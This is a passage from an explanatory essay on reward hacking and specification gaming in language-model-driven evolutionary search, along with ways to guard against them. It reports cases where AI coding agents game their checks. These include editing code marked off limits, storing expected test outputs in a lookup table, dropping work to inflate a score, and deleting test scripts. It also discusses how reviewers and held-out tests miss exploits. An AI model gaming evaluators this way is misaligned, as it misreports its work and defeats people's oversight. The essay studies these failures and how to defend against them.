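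In a longer run, the best program after 1,073 iterations scored 90.7 on the search's own test with 83% of the data to discard, close to the 91.2 of the best method in the study. By iteration 1,264, a program that exploited the loophole by again keeping all the data had replaced it, with a score of 95.6. This time the change was in code that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's default prompt to the language model left out the markers, and the software accepted edits outside them. The researchers would have got a better program if they had stopped the run earlier.

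### Can a score be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a stand-in for the true goal, or proxy, can never mislead a search. Their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

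where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. The proxy then prefers the policy that is actually worse. Ties don't count.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the only room it omits, the kitchen, is worth no more than either room it counts.

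This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxies are unhackable when an agent can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Two non-constant reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward must therefore either give every policy the same score or prefer a worse policy to a better one in at least one case.

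This happens because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. Suppose cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen are each worth 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0.9 for the kitchen. A policy that, on average, cleans the attic one more time and the kitchen 1.05 fewer times gains 0.055 points on the proxy but loses 0.05 in true value. If the agent can vary its actions in every direction, some exchange like this is always possible.

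Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, but this condition excludes only unusual cases. The finite case is closer to a genetic algorithm that works on bit strings, but the result is of little practical help. If three timetables are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, scoring them 1, 2 and 2 never ranks a worse one above a better one, but the school would need to know the true order to be sure of that.

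The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones. The definition also makes a proxy hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy often won't lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Optimising such a proxy counts as hacking only when it gives a worse result than a chosen reference policy. By this standard, choosing the top scorer from 1,000 candidates with noisy scores would typically not be hacking if the reference is an average candidate, because the top scorer's true value is still well above average.

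*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators where the reward is correct but the simulator differs from reality in how actions lead to outcomes. If the agent can vary its policy freely, the simulator must again rate some worse policy above a better one, unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the simulator or reality makes them all equally good. For finite sets of policies, the reassuring part of the theory doesn't carry over, so there may be no imperfect simulator that avoids this error.

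### The search method or the language model?

Users of language-model-driven evolution might try to avoid specification gaming by choosing a better search method or language model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. Coding agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database, but not the held-out tests, which combined these features in ways the written specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

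None of the three search methods was a genetic algorithm, so the results apply to genetic algorithms only indirectly. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far, much like hill climbing. AIDE builds a tree of programs and usually expands the most promising one. None of them uses crossover or maintains a population whose members compete to reproduce.

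Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model's capability. Nearly all models passed almost all visible tests, but those that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. No search method was consistently best. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

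The conclusion is plausible, but the gap measures more than gaming. In the most common failure, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones for this reason. A weaker model may be unable to build the whole system, which would widen its gap even if it never exploited a test. Deliberate exploits were rare, so the study is better evidence of how capability affects the quality of programs than of how it affects cheating.

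The search can still matter a great deal in a single run, as one of the exploits shows. Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE used only the visible score, so it selected the table. A classical genetic algorithm using that score would have favoured the table too.

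More searching didn't reliably reduce the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

Poudel and colleagues recommend using a stronger language model, which they expect to leave off-limits code alone more often, even when the software doesn't enforce the limits. They haven't tested this, since all four runs they compared used the same model. A stronger model may write better programs but also find exploits that a weaker one would miss.

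## How can people keep results within what they meant?

People need safeguards around the search even with a different search method or a stronger language model, because neither reliably prevents specification gaming. It is best to add these safeguards before the run, because selection can't favour candidates for using a loophole that is already closed.

### An evaluator that candidates can't alter

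A candidate program should have no way to change how the evaluator scores it. The simplest protection is to run the candidate separately, without access to the correct answers, and let the evaluator read only the candidate's output. This would have stopped the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files.

Separation is harder when the candidate does part of the measuring. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model. Each candidate is a complete training program, including the formula that measures the model's errors, so it could score well by replacing that formula with one that gives lower numbers. To prevent this, the evaluator substitutes its own error formula, training data and test data each time it runs a candidate. The best evolved program finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the best existing one.

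This protection also excludes some legitimate improvements, since a better error formula might have made training faster. The researchers accept that loss in exchange for a score they can trust. A protected evaluator can still measure the wrong thing, so its author also has to check what the score doesn't measure.

### Checks on every required property

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three evolutionary systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One problem involved a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made of many smaller networks called experts. The candidates had to copy the busiest experts and distribute the copies so that no processor had much more work than the others. The evaluator measured balance as the average load divided by the highest load.

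One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Ignoring work can improve the balance because it lowers the heaviest loads. For example, if four processors have loads of 10, 10, 10 and 50, the average is 20 and the balance is 20/50, or 0.4. If the program drops 40 units of work from the last processor, all four loads are 10 and the balance is a perfect 1. The researchers prevented this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

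An evaluator should apply such requirements before it scores quality, as Poudel and colleagues did after their cache programs kept all the data. It also needs a rule for crashes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. An evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory enlarging their boards to include that square, and their crashes counted as losses. Voiding these games would have removed the advantage.

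Even a sensible limit can apply to the wrong quantity. When researchers limited the processor time that GenProg's candidate programs could use, some slept forever, which used almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Strict checks can discard useful code along with code that exploits loopholes. Cheng and colleagues found that one candidate program exceeded a 600-second limit, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run. They recommend keeping failed programs with a low score or trying to repair them. This is compatible with strict checks as long as a failed program can't be chosen as the run's best.

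### Varied test conditions

A program can meet every requirement in one test and fail under slightly different conditions. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for running jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. Rules evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, and evolving them on more varied patterns reduced the problem. Each added pattern makes every evaluation longer, so the search can test fewer candidates in the same computing time.

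The amount of test detail given to the language model also matters. On the same problem, costs fell by 7.7% when it received only the overall result, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting, meaning that the programs became too closely tailored to the tests. Varied conditions therefore offer less protection if the language model can write a special rule for each one.

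### Limits on which code may change

Some systems let the language model rewrite a whole file, while others let it replace only particular passages. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made reward hacking considerably more frequent and harder to notice.

One task was to place language models on processors with limited memory. One rewrite of the program deleted the variable that stored the memory limit. Checking the limit then caused an error, but the program caught the error and carried on. In another task, the language model was supposed to change only the function that chose routes for sending data. A full rewrite left out some of the data, so it appeared to cut costs by 90%.

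These cases show how a rewrite can remove a constraint, but Cheng and colleagues don't give the rate of hacking for each kind of edit. The protection also depends on the software. In experiments by Poudel and colleagues, OpenEvolve accepted edits outside the permitted blocks, so asking for small edits wasn't enough. A simple remedy is to compare the protected code before and after each edit and reject any candidate that changes it.

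Scoped edits can't close a loophole inside the code that the search is allowed to change. They also make it harder to try an approach that requires changes in several places. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with scoped edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before the switch, they advise removing from the file any code that the search doesn't need.

### A second reviewer during the run

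If a loophole does get through, a second reviewer can keep it from spreading. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system for language-model-driven evolution that includes such a reviewer. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate coding agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A flagged program can't become a parent, however high its score.

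The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens each. The same small model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, did all the reviewing. The table covers the runs in which the agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Reviewer | Average programs per run | Share flagged | Best valid score |
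|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | Not measured | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | Not measured | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. Such scores are impossible, because non-overlapping circles in the square have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers removed every score above 3 before comparing the results.

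According to the paper's text, the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid scores are the same. When the agents could consult the database, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best score was slightly lower with the reviewer (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Reviewing also used tokens that could have gone toward generating more candidates. With only two runs per setting, the small differences may be due to chance.

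The experiment suggests that a stronger model can find exploits that a weaker one misses. No program by the weaker model scored above 3 even without the reviewer, so a lenient reviewer wasn't the only reason its programs went unflagged. But the experiment covered only one task, and nobody measured how many of the flagged programs were honest or how many exploits the reviewer missed.

Even an accurate reviewer may not be enough in a long run. If it has a 95% chance of catching each exploit, independently of the others, and the search produces 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Selection can then copy that exploit, and a reviewer that missed the original may well miss its descendants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an evolutionary search exploited its evaluator, and the researchers fixed this by replacing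 scores with comparisons.

A short program can check a circle packing by confirming that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, so the task doesn't really need a reviewer. A reviewer is more useful when people can recognise an exploit but can't write a rule that excludes it.

The review can also happen before the software runs a candidate. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes this for reinforcement learning, after models had learned to shuffle a sample answer and submit it. A language model checks each program first, and any program it flags for reward hacking scores −0.5 without being run. This saves computing time, but the check can't use the program's results.

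### Held-out tests and language-model judges

After the run, people can test the winning program on data that the search never used for scoring. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared such held-out tests with language-model judges on 154 programming problems. It tested coding agents, not evolutionary search, so its results don't show how well either method works when a population can build on an exploit.

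The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers kept back 30% of them, up to ten per problem. Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified them as follows:

| What the program did | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that worked only in some cases | 3 |
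| An honest attempt that was too slow or missed an unusual case | 4 |

Failing a held-out test is therefore a good reason to inspect a program but doesn't prove that it cheated. The four honest programs each failed only one held-out test. Held-out tests also missed three faulty programs from Claude Code, which used shortcuts that passed every visible and held-out test. The researchers drew the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets could lack the cases that would have exposed the shortcuts.

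The language-model judges did well on the 145 problems with clear requirements, where GPT-5 produced one false alarm and missed none of the known cases. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some arguably correct answers, it produced two false alarms and missed two cases. The 308 programs used to compare the judges included only 12 confirmed cases. People didn't read every program that the judges had passed, so the true number of misses could be higher.

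Gabor and colleagues think that exploits are probably easier to detect in short competition programs than in large projects. Their overall false-alarm rate with GPT-5 was 1%, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found 4.6% on more complex tasks. If an evolutionary run excluded every flagged candidate, it would lose 25 of 2,500 honest candidates at the first rate and 115 at the second. Some of those could be unusual but good solutions, like the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows.

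A third method, checking whether an agent had changed the test files, also raised false alarms. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script, but only after a correct solution had passed the tests.

Held-out tests become less reliable when people use them repeatedly. Choosing between many programs by their held-out scores favours lucky results, just as choosing by the search's own scores does. The same can happen more gradually if people revise the evaluator each time they check the held-out results, as in the workflow of Kramár and colleagues. A fair final test then needs data that played no part in these decisions.

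### Proof and exhaustive checking

Testing every possible input is safer than testing a sample, but rarely feasible. A program that compares two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 585 years.

A proof can cover all of these cases, or even infinitely many, while tests can miss an exception. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An evaluator that tested only the first 40 values would give a perfect score to the claim that the formula always produces primes.

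*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that in such work AlphaEvolve finds explicit constructions that a program can check, but doesn't prove theorems. Mathematicians then have to show that a pattern in the tested cases holds in general.

Sometimes the proof is a calculation repeated more carefully. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a tighter upper bound on ω, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. AlphaEvolve changed an optimisation program that took about five hours to produce each bound.

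Computers normally round numbers during such calculations, so a bound could look slightly better than it was. The researchers therefore converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so that rounding couldn't make a false bound appear valid. For example, ln 2 is 0.69314…, so they could use 0.6932 where a larger value is safe and 0.6931 where a smaller one is.

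Such a check takes expert work to write, and it needs a precise statement to prove. For many programs, the natural statement is that the new version always does the same as the old one. Cheng and colleagues note that whether this holds is generally undecidable for arbitrary changes to database query plans, so no algorithm can settle every case.

### Simplifying and inspecting the winner

People can also read the winning program, which is easier if software first removes code that does nothing. Shorter programs may also work better on new data. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) looked at programs that had passed every training example on 18 benchmark problems. On average, 79.9% of these programs in a run also worked perfectly on new examples, compared with 84.3% of the final simplified programs. Among runs that reached the shortest program found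 for a problem, the figure was 100%.

But the shortest program that passes a weak test can still be wrong, like the GenProg program that always returned an empty list.

Simplifying candidates during the run can improve results, but it is riskier than simplifying only the winner. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) tested simplification during searches for formulas that fit data and found that it improved results on five of six datasets, although the extra computing may become less worthwhile late in a run. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) warns that removing redundant code can cause premature convergence. A possible reason is that code with no current effect can become useful after a later mutation.

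Experts who inspect results can notice a missing requirement that no test covers, as when a geologist rejected the chaotic piles of rock. Cheng and colleagues could understand the main ideas of all their evolved programs, which averaged 262 to 458 lines depending on the system. An expert can manage programs of that length, but can't read every candidate in a large run. Small errors can also escape attention, such as the few missing characters that made Poudel and colleagues' cache programs keep all their data.

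The expert's time can easily cost more than the search. Cheng and colleagues' runs cost at most $30 each, but a researcher typically spent a few hours to a few days preparing each problem.

Repeated runs help people decide where to look. If half of all runs exploit a loophole, there is an 87.5% chance that four independent runs will include some that exploit it and some that don't. A large gap between the scores is then a warning. There is also a 6.25% chance that all four will exploit it, and their scores may then look reassuringly consistent. Four runs also take four times as much computation as one.

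### Ofria's repairs

Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria needed several fixes to stop a population of self-copying digital organisms from evolving in a way he didn't want. He wanted to study how the population adapted to harmful mutations when mutation rates were high. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run faster and so replicate faster, and he wanted to keep such gains out of the study.

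1. Ofria paused the system after every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. He removed any mutant that replicated faster. Replication rates levelled off for a while but then began to rise again.
2. He discovered that the test environment always used the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their true speed. He changed the inputs to match the random ones in the main environment.
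3. Replication rates still rose. Some organisms now used the random inputs to perform the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main environment.
4. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that tried to replicate faster than its ancestors had. This finally stopped the increase.

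Repeating the test would have helped less than one might expect. An organism that performs a task 10% of the time passes a single test 90% of the time and ten tests in a row 35% of the time. The last repair worked because Ofria stopped relying on a separate test and measured replication rates directly.

### Do the repairs come to an end?

People can stop making repairs when they can write a complete check of what they want. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. In the simplest version, no two rows may both have ones in the same two columns. The table with rows 011, 101 and 110 satisfies this rule because each pair of rows has ones in common in only one column.

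A table with 30 rows has 435 pairs of rows, and a program can check them all almost instantly. If the program is correct, any table that passes is valid, regardless of how the search found it, so the search can't get a high score with an invalid table. Showing that no valid table has more ones requires a separate proof.

Mathematical checks can still have gaps. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it was meant to hold at every point. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

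A mathematician can repair this check permanently. If the function's slope is never steeper than L and the checked points are h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between a checked point and the places closest to it. The evaluator should therefore require every checked value to be greater than Lh/2. For cos(2πx), L is about 6.28 and h is 1, so the checked values would have to exceed 3.14. The function never exceeds 1, so the evaluator rejects it.

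A physical design has no equivalent check. Engineers can test a fan blade in a better simulator and then build it, but they can't list every combination of wear, temperature and manufacturing error it might meet. If the blade passes 300 independent tests, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases, because a blade with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the blade will face in use and the search didn't use those tests to choose it.

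Requirements can also change after testing, as they did when NASA moved its ST5 satellites to a lower orbit. People have to decide when the remaining risk in such designs is small enough to accept, and a desk fan needs far less testing than a jet engine.
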